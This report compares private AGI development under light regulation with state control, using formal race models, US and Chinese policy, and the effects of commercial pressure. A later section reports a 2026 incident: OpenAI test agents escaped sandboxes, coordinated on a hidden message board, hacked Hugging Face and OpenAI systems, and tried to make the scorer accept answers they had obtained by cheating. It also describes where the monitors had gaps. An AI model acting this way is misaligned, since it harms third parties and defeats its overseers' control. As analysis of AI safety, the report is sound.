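# Private AGI development under light regulation versus state control: which is safer?

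## The two arrangements and the risks to compare

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, at least as well as they do. In the United States, the organisations trying to build it are private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and federal law leaves most of the important choices to them. Politicians, economists and some of the companies' own executives have asked whether a technology with such military and economic importance should stay in private hands or be controlled by a government, as nuclear weapons are. People argue about this on many grounds, including how the profits should be divided, but this report is only about which arrangement makes it less likely that the first AGI does catastrophic harm.

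A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models. Training means running enormous quantities of text and other data through a program and adjusting the many billions of numbers inside it until its output is good. A training run takes thousands of specialised chips and can last months. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model and try to remove the safeguards the developer built in. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can refuse a customer or withdraw the model, but not once the weights have been published or stolen.

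Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is a research problem because developers do not write a model's aims into it directly. They train it by rewarding output that looks right, and a system can produce such output for reasons they did not want or do not know about. People can also disagree about whose intentions the system should follow. In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, over military uses of its model, Claude, that the company would not allow. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the dispute was about who decides what counts as lawful, safe or strategically necessary use. Better alignment would not have settled it, because the company and the department wanted the same model to do different things.

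### Who decides what

Light regulation, as the term is used here, means rules that make private developers disclose, report or submit to voluntary testing, but leave the decision to train and release with them. State control means that a government decides what developers train, who has access and what they release, whether or not it owns the developer. Each is a package of decision rights, and in their pure forms the packages look like this:

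| Decision | Light regulation | State control |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to start a training run, and how large | The developer, which may have to notify a government | The government, by order or by permit |
| Who may use the model and who may handle the weights | The developer, through its terms of use and its own security | The government, through clearances and lists of approved users |
| Whether to release a model | The developer, after tests that it chooses or agrees to | The government, which may keep the model secret |
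| Whether to pause | Each developer, for itself alone | The government, for every developer under its control |
| Who may inspect | Auditors and researchers whom the developer admits, and officials so far as disclosure rules reach | Officials and those they clear; legislators and courts so far as secrecy allows |

Under light regulation, courts still hear claims for damages and prosecutors can still bring charges, but no official can order a developer in advance not to train or release a particular model.

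Much of the later argument depends on outside scrutiny, which means examination of a developer by people it does not employ or command, such as auditors, regulators, researchers, courts and the press. State control can reduce outside scrutiny even while bringing in many more inspectors. A government official who inspects a private company is an outsider to it, but one who inspects a government project is closer to a colleague of the people under inspection and may share their superiors.

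### The range in between

A government can move from light regulation to state control in steps, and it need not take them in order. The mildest step is to require developers to report to the government. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers of powerful models to share their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. A reporting requirement leaves decisions with the developers, but it gives officials the knowledge they would need to seek more control.

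Pre-release testing goes a little further, since government evaluators examine the model before the public can use it. The test is only advisory if the developer may release the model despite a bad result, but a test the developer must pass is a licence. Licensing is the first point on the range at which a government can block a developer from going ahead. A licensing regime might cover training runs above a certain size, releases, or both, roughly as drug regulators approve medicines before sale.

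Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to accept government contracts for national defence and fulfil them before other orders. Anthropic had ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War suggested that it might invoke the act to impose its own contract terms. A compelled contract of this kind leaves training and public release with the company but removes its right to refuse the state as a customer.

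A stronger form of state control is what The Cairo Review calls operational integration, with classified development streams, secure facilities for selected models, and officials who direct how much computing capacity goes to each purpose. The strongest form is the centralised project, in which a country merges its frontier development into one government-directed programme. Supporters and critics tend to call this a Manhattan Project for AI, after the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

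Since 2024 some writers on AI policy have used the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual movement along this range. They argue that a government which wants control over frontier AI will seldom need to buy or seize anything. It can place liaison officers inside the companies, demand seats on their boards, vet their customers or require approval for large training runs, adding measures as its national security worries grow. Total nationalization, with a transfer of ownership, would be a last resort. These writers are forecasting how governments will behave, not recommending it, and their reasons are mostly practical. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that no court could resolve quickly, and the developers' AI work is closely tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products that no government is eager to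 run.

People use "soft nationalization" for nearly opposite things. Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* relays the view of Fortune magazine's AI editor that the threat against Anthropic was a kind of soft nationalization, which is control without ownership. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) applies "soft" to equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships, which may well be ownership without control. From here on, the term means only control without ownership.

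### Why ownership settles little

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government should own half of the large AI companies, and R Street Institute cites reports that senior Trump administration officials held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a portion of the profits. Taking a portion of the profits would not change any row of the table above. Shares carry votes, and a large enough holding could give the government control, but only if it used the votes to direct training and release, which a treasury that wanted dividends might prefer not to do.

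A state can also control a model without owning it, as a 2026 case showed. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 for a time because it believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business had raised the alarm with officials. The government owned neither the company nor the model, yet for a while it controlled who could use the model. The Cairo Review concludes from the episode that the contest is now over authority, with no settled procedure for deciding who has it. Many details remain secret or in dispute, so the case is poor evidence on whether the restriction was wise.

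China is a similar case on a larger scale. Its leading developers include private firms, but the authorities can steer them through model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so they have less need to seize the firms.

State control could cover the whole AI industry or only part of it. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, divides the industry into foundation models, the chips, power and data centres beneath them, and the thousands of firms that build applications. He grants that the safety case for public ownership has some force for the models but thinks it barely applies to the applications. That seems right, and this comparison covers only frontier models.

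### The United States in December 2026

The United States' formal rules put it near the light end of the range. Private shareholders own the frontier developers, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers volunteer early access to their most capable models, and its section on these models does not authorise a licensing requirement. Some states, including California, have reporting laws. A White House accord of September 2026 amounts to self-regulation without an enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its six signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Government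 involvement goes somewhat further in practice. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access to new models and consultation around major launches, even though the order makes early access voluntary. The Cairo Review judged around the middle of the year that the country was not close to formal nationalization but that its leading developers were coming to operate like regulated strategic infrastructure, and the autumn's voluntary pledges do not change that judgement.

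### Three harms as yardsticks

"Safer" has to mean safer against something. Three harms serve as yardsticks throughout.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. It requires both a failure of alignment and a system that people can no longer switch off, because it is too capable or too deeply built into the economy or the armed forces. Smaller alignment failures, far less harmful than an AGI that nobody could shut down, already reach the courts. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the plaintiffs argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is no defence.

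Theft or misuse of models includes a foreign intelligence service copying the weights and a criminal using an ordinary paid account. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, because a system that good at finding software flaws could be dangerous if misused. Others worry that models could be used to attack power grids and banks, or to help design a lethal pathogen. In all these cases the system does what its user wants, so aligning it better with the user's wishes would not prevent the harm.

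In a seizure of power by a small group, people already in charge of the system, whether executives, officials or both together, use it to take or keep control of a country illegally. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, who could refuse to help. A group with an obedient AGI would need far fewer of them. Here too, alignment in the narrow sense offers no protection, and it may make things worse, because a perfectly obedient system is more useful to usurpers.

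There is no common scale for these three harms, so two people can agree on every fact about an arrangement and still rank it differently because one most fears theft and the other most fears a coup. This probably explains some of the public disagreement. Effects on growth, jobs and the distribution of wealth matter a good deal in their own right, but they enter this comparison only where they make one of the three harms more or less likely.

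### Who has argued for what

The best-known remark in favour of a government project comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of the private developer OpenAI. He was answering questions on X at about the time OpenAI was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon, a session covered in Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that he did not know, and that it did not look very likely on the current trajectory, as Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. People who quote only the first half present his musing as a proposal. In the same session he called for a close partnership between governments and the companies, which is much less than state control.

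In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalisation, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. When readers took him to be suggesting a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government should use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett have made a milder case for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna, who reports their case at length, would rather the state regulate the industry than be its main participant.

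Thierer rejects every form of government ownership and centralised control, including the equity stakes, and prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation. His objections concern competition, innovation, national competitiveness and freedom of speech, so only part of his case is directly relevant to the three yardsticks.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined the strongest form of state control more closely than most. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), its self-described rough research note, finds it very unclear overall whether centralising would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought would prefer work on improving either outcome to work on making a centralised project more likely. However, the paper considers how many projects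 there should be, not who should control them. A government could in principle direct several competing developers, so the effects of competition need to be separated from the effects of state control.

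## How the number of competitors affects safety

A developer that fears losing a race has a reason to skip precautions, and a government that merged the developers would remove some of the rivals each of them fears. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem with simple algebra. The model separates the number of competitors from how much they mind losing to each other, while a merger would change both at once.

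### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

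Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader chooses the highest safety level, s, at which the second team won't try to overtake it. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the second team, the chance that its AI works. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of seeing a rival succeed, where e is the level of enmity. The second team therefore holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. So the leader chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.2 when enmity is 1.

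The number of teams matters through D. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range in which all values are equally likely, and the more teams there are, the closer together the top two tend to be. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the chance that the gap exceeds t is (1 − t)^n. Averaging the leader's safety over all possible gaps gives

mean safety = [1 − (1 − e)^(n+1)] / [e(n + 1)]

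which agrees with the paper's own expression for the probability of disaster. The paper plots curves and prints no figures for particular cases, so the numbers below are a fresh calculation from its formulas, not results that it reports.

| Teams | Enmity | Mean safety if all capabilities are public | If each team knows only its own | If no team knows any, even its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
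| 3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Suppose the six teams are five American developers and one Chinese developer, with all capabilities public. Merging the American teams leaves two competitors. If enmity (e) stays at 0.5, the merger raises mean safety from 0.28 to 0.58. But if the merger turns a mostly commercial contest into one between two hostile national projects, with e = 1, mean safety rises to only 0.33. If there were only two American developers and one Chinese developer to begin with, the same increase in enmity would make the merger harmful, lowering mean safety from 0.47 to 0.33. In that case, the merger improves safety only if enmity stays below about 0.69. The effect of merging domestic teams therefore depends on how it changes enmity with foreign competitors and on how many serious competitors there were beforehand.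 Nobody has measured e, and it is hard to see how anyone would, so these figures can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size.

### What competitors know about each other

The last two columns of the table concern a result that Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for each team to know only its own capability (private knowledge) or every team's (public knowledge) depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. In the table, public knowledge is safer at an enmity of 0.5, and the two are equally safe at an enmity of 1. If the range of capabilities is twice as wide, so that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less, two fully hostile teams reach a mean safety of 0.67 with private knowledge but 0.58 with public knowledge. With public knowledge, a leader takes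 risks whenever the runner-up is close, whereas with private knowledge only a weak team takes large risks, and a weak team seldom wins. Knowing a rival's progress therefore tends to raise risk when enmity is high or when skill matters much more than risk-taking.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score wins even if its lead is tiny. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let chance affect who wins. In their model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public information is less risky than private information, except in races where a small lead is highly decisive.

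Competitors may also want to know whether a rival has stopped. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange and models two firms advancing a technology. Each advance by the leading firm raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and either firm can stop permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before a definite threshold, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes. If each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is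 a type that never stops, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium.

Faster detection does not always help. At middling levels of trust, it can give each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which removes the equilibrium in which both stop early. Detection is also unlikely to be immediate in practice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that AI firms' internal capabilities become observable only after a lag, to reflect the gap between what firms have released and what they have in-house.

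A government with authority over all domestic developers can check their computing records and confirm that each has stopped development, which the developers could not easily do for one another. But it may be harder for a foreign government to find out whether a classified national project has stopped than it is now with companies that sell their models to the public.

### What the 2013 model leaves out

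Several of the model's simplifications bear on the choice between private and state development. It assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, although an American developer presumably minds losing to another American developer less than losing to a Chinese one. It also assumes that a merged team is no more capable than the teams that formed it. It includes no customers, courts or regulators, and no team learns anything about safety during the race. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a second AGI that a more careless team finishes three months later adds no risk. The model covers only loss of control, not theft, misuse or a seizure of power.

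Changing one or two of these assumptions can reverse the effect of adding competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that every player ends up with a working product unless there is a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe depends on whichever player restrains its technology least. In this model, a lone developer is fairly careful and two competitors are the most reckless. Each further competitor reduces the recklessness, because a small relaxation of safeguards becomes less likely to decide who wins. In the equilibrium condition, the incentive to be reckless is multiplied by (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor is 0.25 for two players and about 0.14 for six. The result requires the prize to be small relative to the catastrophe. The equilibrium condition implies that two players are worse than three only if the keenest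 player would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe, which is a reasonable assumption if the catastrophe is human extinction. If Polborn is right, merging the developers in each of two countries into a national project would produce the most dangerous number of competitors.

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves more of it into speed and raises the risk. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that drops out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope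 to win. The two models differ largely in what a firm gives up for safety. In the 2025 model, a firm that shows restraint gives up only competitive strength, whereas in the 2026 model safety uses up resources that could have gone into speed. Alignment research needs staff and chips, so the 2026 model looks closer to the real industry, though a judgement about one assumption hardly settles the matter.

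Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the state could help slow the race without any merger or control over private firms. A government project that put safety first could compete alongside the companies, and its caution could lead them to slow down too. The project would have to commit convincingly to going slowly, which is not what most advocates of a national AGI project have in mind.

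### A merger or a speed limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the domestic race. It covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but a lab that slows down alone reduces its chance of winning a commercial prize.

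| Arrangement in Gan's model | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 | 53% |
| One research limit for all labs, delay capped at 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| One research limit for all labs, no cap on delay | 69 | 6% |

These figures are not a forecast, because the 18 months and the 75% for three labs are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the rest follows from them. The comparisons between rows are more informative. Going from three labs to two removes 22 percentage points of risk, while a common rule that binds all three removes 69. Gan's formula implies that a single merged lab would choose the same pace as the common rule, because it has no rival to beat and bears all of the hazard its speed creates. A merger and a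 binding speed limit are therefore equally effective against domestic racing, but the speed limit leaves several developers in existence.

A binding speed limit is already state control, though it is a form of licensing and far short of a centralised project. Light regulation is much less safe in the model. The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before. If one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less. Even a rule that made every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, would lower the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs would offset some of the benefit by racing harder.

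Two weaknesses in Gan's model matter for the comparison. The main version assumes that adding a lab does not by itself add danger. When each lab instead carries a fixed hazard, individual labs may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan computed, from one lab to five. The more serious weakness is that the model omits foreign competitors. The row with the 12-month cap gives some idea of how they might change the result. If fear of China meant that the United States would tolerate only a year's delay, the common rule would leave a 47% risk.

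Hardly any of this theory has been tested on people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had preregistered their predictions that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that a personal taste for risk would predict unsafe moves, but the data supported neither. In analyses they had not planned beforehand, players were more likely to make an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in only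 one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The risk in the game was also private, so a reckless player endangered nobody else. Still, people matched a rival's recklessness, as one would expect if racing is self-reinforcing.

### Forethought's case on racing

In the models, a merger changes only the number of competitors. Forethought considers what else would change. A single Western project would have no Western competitor, but teams inside it might still race each other for chips and promotion. Regulation could also calm a race between several companies, so a single project should be compared with well-regulated companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because it gives companies an incentive to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research so as to look more responsible than their rivals, and to build safer products so far as customers want them and can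 tell the difference. A merger would end this "race to the top" along with the pressure to cut corners on safety.

The last qualification seems important. Customers can tell whether a model gives bad answers, but not whether it would resist correction in circumstances that have not yet arisen, which is what loss of control depends on. Developers could therefore compete to improve visible reliability while lowering their standards on everything else. Forethought claims only that the first kind of competition makes the domestic race less harmful than it would otherwise be, and does not claim to know the net effect of both for AGI.

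Forethought's best guess in 2024 rested partly on the view that regulating the bad effects of a domestic race was "pretty feasible". Two years later, neither federal law nor the White House accord limits how fast the companies develop AI. Forethought listed the failure of regulation among the ways it could be wrong, and on present evidence that looks like the most likely one. This strengthens the case for some kind of state control, though on Gan's figures it strengthens the case for a binding limit as much as for a merger.

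The argument about China depends on the size of the American lead. A single project could extend that lead by pooling the computing power now spread over several companies. The United States would then have more time to slow down between human-level and superhuman AI, when Forethought thinks safety work is most valuable. Speeding up now could therefore reduce racing at that stage. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a larger lead (D) likewise allows a higher level of safety (s). But a merger that doubled enmity would have to more than double the lead to improve safety.

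Forethought gives several reasons why centralising might not increase the United States' lead over China. A centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects could mean less innovation. China might centralise in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. It might also try harder to steal model weights.

A lead is useful only if the leader is willing to give some of it up for safety. In the 2013 model, the leader automatically converts its whole advantage into safety. A government that had persuaded voters and legislators to fund a project to beat China would find it awkward to announce, once ahead, that it was pausing the project for a year. Forethought mentions this as one consideration among many, but it is probably the biggest difference between the model and how a real leader would likely use its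 lead. Private companies with a lead also face commercial pressure not to pause, so either kind of leader would be reluctant to do so.

A state that is far behind may also deploy a risky technology before it has learned to make it safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model when states do this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, the laggard waits until it has caught up if the competitors are only moderately hostile or if the laggard is not very capable. Neither condition is certain to hold between the United States and China after a declared contest for supremacy.

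### How China might respond

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the first was that Congress should establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* describes the proposed means as long-term contracts and funding for leading AI companies, although the historical comparison suggests a merger. In terms of the 2013 model, this would leave the number of American teams about the same and announce a high level of enmity to the world, a combination that seems unlikely to be good in any version of the model.

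The largest unknown is whether China would respond in kind if the United States centralised AGI development. There is no direct evidence, because the United States has not done so. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they urge the United States not to provoke the race it fears. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the findings of a joint investigation of Chinese models. It concluded that China gives away model weights as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make the rest of the world dependent on Chinese AI. Although the committee is critical of Beijing, the strategy it describes is aimed at winning markets rather than reaching AGI quickly. A country could do both, so this is only weak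 support for the judgement of Rendall and colleagues.

The committee also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities that its developers extracted from American models. If so, a centralised project that kept its best models off the market might widen the American lead simply by denying Chinese developers access to them. But Beijing would then have a stronger motive to build up its own research.

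The argument for an American project also gives China a reason to respond to it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. A rival that shares those assumptions would have to act before the other side succeeded, so the race raises the risk of war between great powers as well as loss of control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from investment theory, in which great uncertainty and a possible disaster normally favour waiting. It finds that once governments see the loss from coming second as unlimited, it becomes rational for them to dismantle safeguards to move faster.

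Belief in a race can lead developers to accept more risk even if their rival is making little effort. Polborn writes that scientists on the original Manhattan Project feared an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model at all. According to Albert Speer, a similar fear contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb.

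Some proposals try to get the benefits of a merger without the hostility. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the companies. It would start with a pilot project, later absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that this could be less adversarial than a purely national project or one run by a large technology company. Allies such as Britain and Japan might well agree, but China could easily find the partnership more threatening than today's companies, because it would unite America's developers with those of its allies and use access to advanced chips as the incentive to join.

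Forethought guesses that China would speed up in response to an American merger, so centralising would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. More recent evidence on Chinese strategy makes this somewhat more worrying, because it suggests that China is not yet going as fast as it can and so has more room to accelerate. The main reason the guess could be wrong is a shortage of chips. If China cannot get enough computing power to compete, it may be unable to respond, and the merger would then give the United States a larger lead.

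## What commercial pressure does inside a private developer

Many people inside a company determine its level of safety, although models of racing treat each developer as a single player. They decide such things as whether to monitor a test or stop one that has gone wrong, and they do so with a release date in view. The date matters because frontier developers spend heavily on chips before a model earns anything, and much of that money comes from investors who expect fast growth. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as Basu notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Customers can move to a rival's newer model, so a late release loses sales, and slower growth makes such a valuation hard to defend. Colleagues notice at once when a manager delays a test to add monitoring,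 but not when the monitoring prevents an accident.

### Ignored warnings at OpenAI

In the best-documented case, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. This was months before its models broke out of their test environments. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The account is from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which Business Standard reprinted. The reporters saw the employees' messages, but they relied on workers who spoke without permission for the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures.

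According to the same story, independent security researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed the company's code and its users' chat logs. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their findings. If so, the company was careless about theft as well as about its models' behaviour. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

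The models escaped during tests of their hacking ability, which OpenAI runs to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In these tests, copies of a model work as agents, carrying out a long task step by step with software tools. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the open internet and, in most tests, apart from one another. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August and the summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

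| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another on an internal software service and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
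| 4–5 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Security staff found the intrusion, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet and rebuilt their message board | Hacking tests restarted on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories | OpenAI did not know |
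| 13–21 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, traced the breach to its own agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into a user's account at another service. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

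At OpenAI's request, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident. They identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce answers to the test questions, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the automatic scorer accept those answers. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to study only 7 to 13 July, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Their brief therefore did not cover the employees' warnings or the 27 June decision to let the test continue, which matter most for judging whether commercial haste was to blame.

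### Which failures were commercial

The missing monitoring is the clearest link between the release date and the accident. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flagged bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on its most advanced training runs and on models its own staff were using, because it considered those the riskiest. The monitors did not run on the tests from which the agents escaped, a gap the two employees had correctly identified. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but this estimate favours OpenAI because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

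Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A company short of chips could use that capacity for research or paying customers, so it has a strong incentive to monitor only the riskiest work, even without explicit deadline pressure.

Commercial pressure does not fully explain what happened, however. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no release date to meet. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, did go on sale. The advice of 27 June looks hasty, as does the restart of 7 July, two days after staff had found agents with administrator rights, but the evidence that a sales deadline caused either is circumstantial. Poor communication was part of the cause, since the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand the significance of the message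 board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

Several other causes would arise in any ambitious project, whoever owned it:

- During training, OpenAI sometimes rewarded models that had got their answers by cheating, which can reinforce the habit.
- The hacking test contained 898 tasks, of which OpenAI's models had never solved 198. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.
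- The agents exploited software flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about.
- OpenAI had switched off safeguards in order to measure what the models could do at full strength. A government laboratory would have the same reason to do so.

Only the first and third of these have nothing to do with how a company sets its priorities. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. The company had protected its product much better than its laboratory. Turning off refusals makes a hacking test more accurate, but leaving out a monitor that only observes the model doesn't improve accuracy.

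Other developers had similar accidents. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs in July and August and disclosed three escapes. Claude models reached other organisations' real servers because an outside testing partner had set up the network barriers wrongly. A model also uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Meta also blamed a testing company's misconfiguration after a model it was developing hacked a third party's system, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that every major AI lab had recent cyber incidents, which would include Google.

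Accidents this widespread could be technical and happen under any owner, but they fit a shared commercial cause just as well, because all these developers are private and race against one another. There is no government-run frontier project to compare them with. The misconfigurations at Anthropic's and Meta's testers could have happened without a deadline, though hurry makes such mistakes more likely.

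The executives' reply to the two employees is different because it gave the release date as the reason. Even that problem comes more from deadlines than from profit. NASA had no shareholders, yet in 1986 it launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers at one of its contractors had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Officials on a government AI project with a date promised to the president could give the same reply. Private ownership makes such deadlines frequent. In September alone, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

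### Two pauses and a cancelled model

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice. In the first pause, announced on 18 August, it halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Besides the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its safety policy committed it to pausing development. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

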